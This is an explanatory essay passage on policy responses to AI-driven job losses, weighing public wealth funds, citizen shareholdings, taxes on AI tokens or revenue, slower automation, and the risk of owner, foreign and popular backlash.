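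A public wealth fund can pay dividends without a new tax each year, but the government still controls the fund. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. Sweden abolished its wage-earner funds after the first change of government that followed their creation.

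Shares that belong to individuals are probably safer because, like a farm, they are harder to take back than a payment is to cancel. Growiec and colleagues call this policy universal basic capital, and it is the only one they compare that changes who owns capital. They warn that ownership will become concentrated again if people can sell or accumulate these shares. Taiwan's small landlords, for example, soon sold the company shares they had received for their land. Citizens who were minority shareholders would also need legal protection against majority owners who kept the profits in the company or moved them elsewhere.

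It is also unclear which assets will earn the profits. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, AI that can do every task makes intelligence abundant, while chips and robots remain scarce. Almost all income eventually goes to the owners of this equipment, and the share paid for AI software falls towards zero. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would therefore help at first but raise very little later. Wossnig instead expects competition to drive down the profit on machines while the owners of AI models keep a lasting surplus.

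The two models disagree because Wossnig assumes that AI models stay expensive to license. If free models became as good as the best commercial ones, the surplus from licensing would disappear, as it did when Wossnig tested the effect of competition. Shares in a wide range of companies would protect citizens in both cases, while a tax on only robots or only AI software could miss most of the profits.

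Slowing automation preserves workers' leverage instead of replacing it, and keeps people in work while governments learn more. But limits on automation need constant enforcement, and every employer would gain by breaking them while its rivals obeyed. A country that acted alone might also lose business to foreign companies that used AI freely.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted such a tax, fund or share scheme specifically for AI. In mid-2026, Brookings, an American think tank, still described taxes on AI use and public stakes in AI companies as proposals, though some had the support of elected politicians. No country has a permanent basic income either, according to Growiec and colleagues.

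Some existing laws come close. The United States has begun to create investment accounts for newborns, and since 1970 it has had a programme that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme often starts late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. So an automatic policy can last for decades and still fail to respond in time.

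### Could the remedy cause the backlash?

A large wealth tax is the most likely of these measures to provoke owners, as California's billionaires showed in 2026, especially if they have early warning. A gradual transfer may also alarm owners if they expect to lose control of their companies, as Swedish owners did. Giving citizens shares without votes would reduce that fear, but citizens would then have less protection against the majority owners.

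For a country that imports AI, the strongest resistance may come from a foreign government. Wossnig recommends a levy on AI revenue, similar to the digital services taxes that several countries have introduced. The United States threatened tariffs of 25% over such taxes, and Canada and India have since dropped theirs. Adopting a levy early would expose a country to that pressure while the tax still raised little, but waiting would let foreign companies acquire more of its economy.

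Popular backlash is a separate danger, and money alone may not prevent it. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of their pay. That share was about the same among people with low, middle and high incomes.

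About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay. In the British part of the survey, these workers supported redistribution most strongly. Workers who cared more about purpose, company or status reacted more sharply to the prospect of AI harming jobs in their industry and were more likely to conclude that the political system was rigged. The survey cannot show that fear of AI caused these views, and people may misjudge what they would do with a guaranteed income. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the research and employs Jacobs.

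In the spring of 2026, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue, according to a Fox News poll cited in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Such low concern gives politicians little reason to work on a settlement now, but it also means a modest measure might pass before either side has organised against it.

Measures that cost little now and grow with AI, such as small shareholdings for every citizen and a tax linked to the labour share, seem least likely to provoke owners. They would also do little harm if the job losses never came. But they would not replace what many people value about work. Only slower automation would keep those people in their present jobs, and it would immediately reduce AI companies' revenue. Anthropic supports slowing automation only once unemployment has reached about 10%, when many of those jobs would already have gone.
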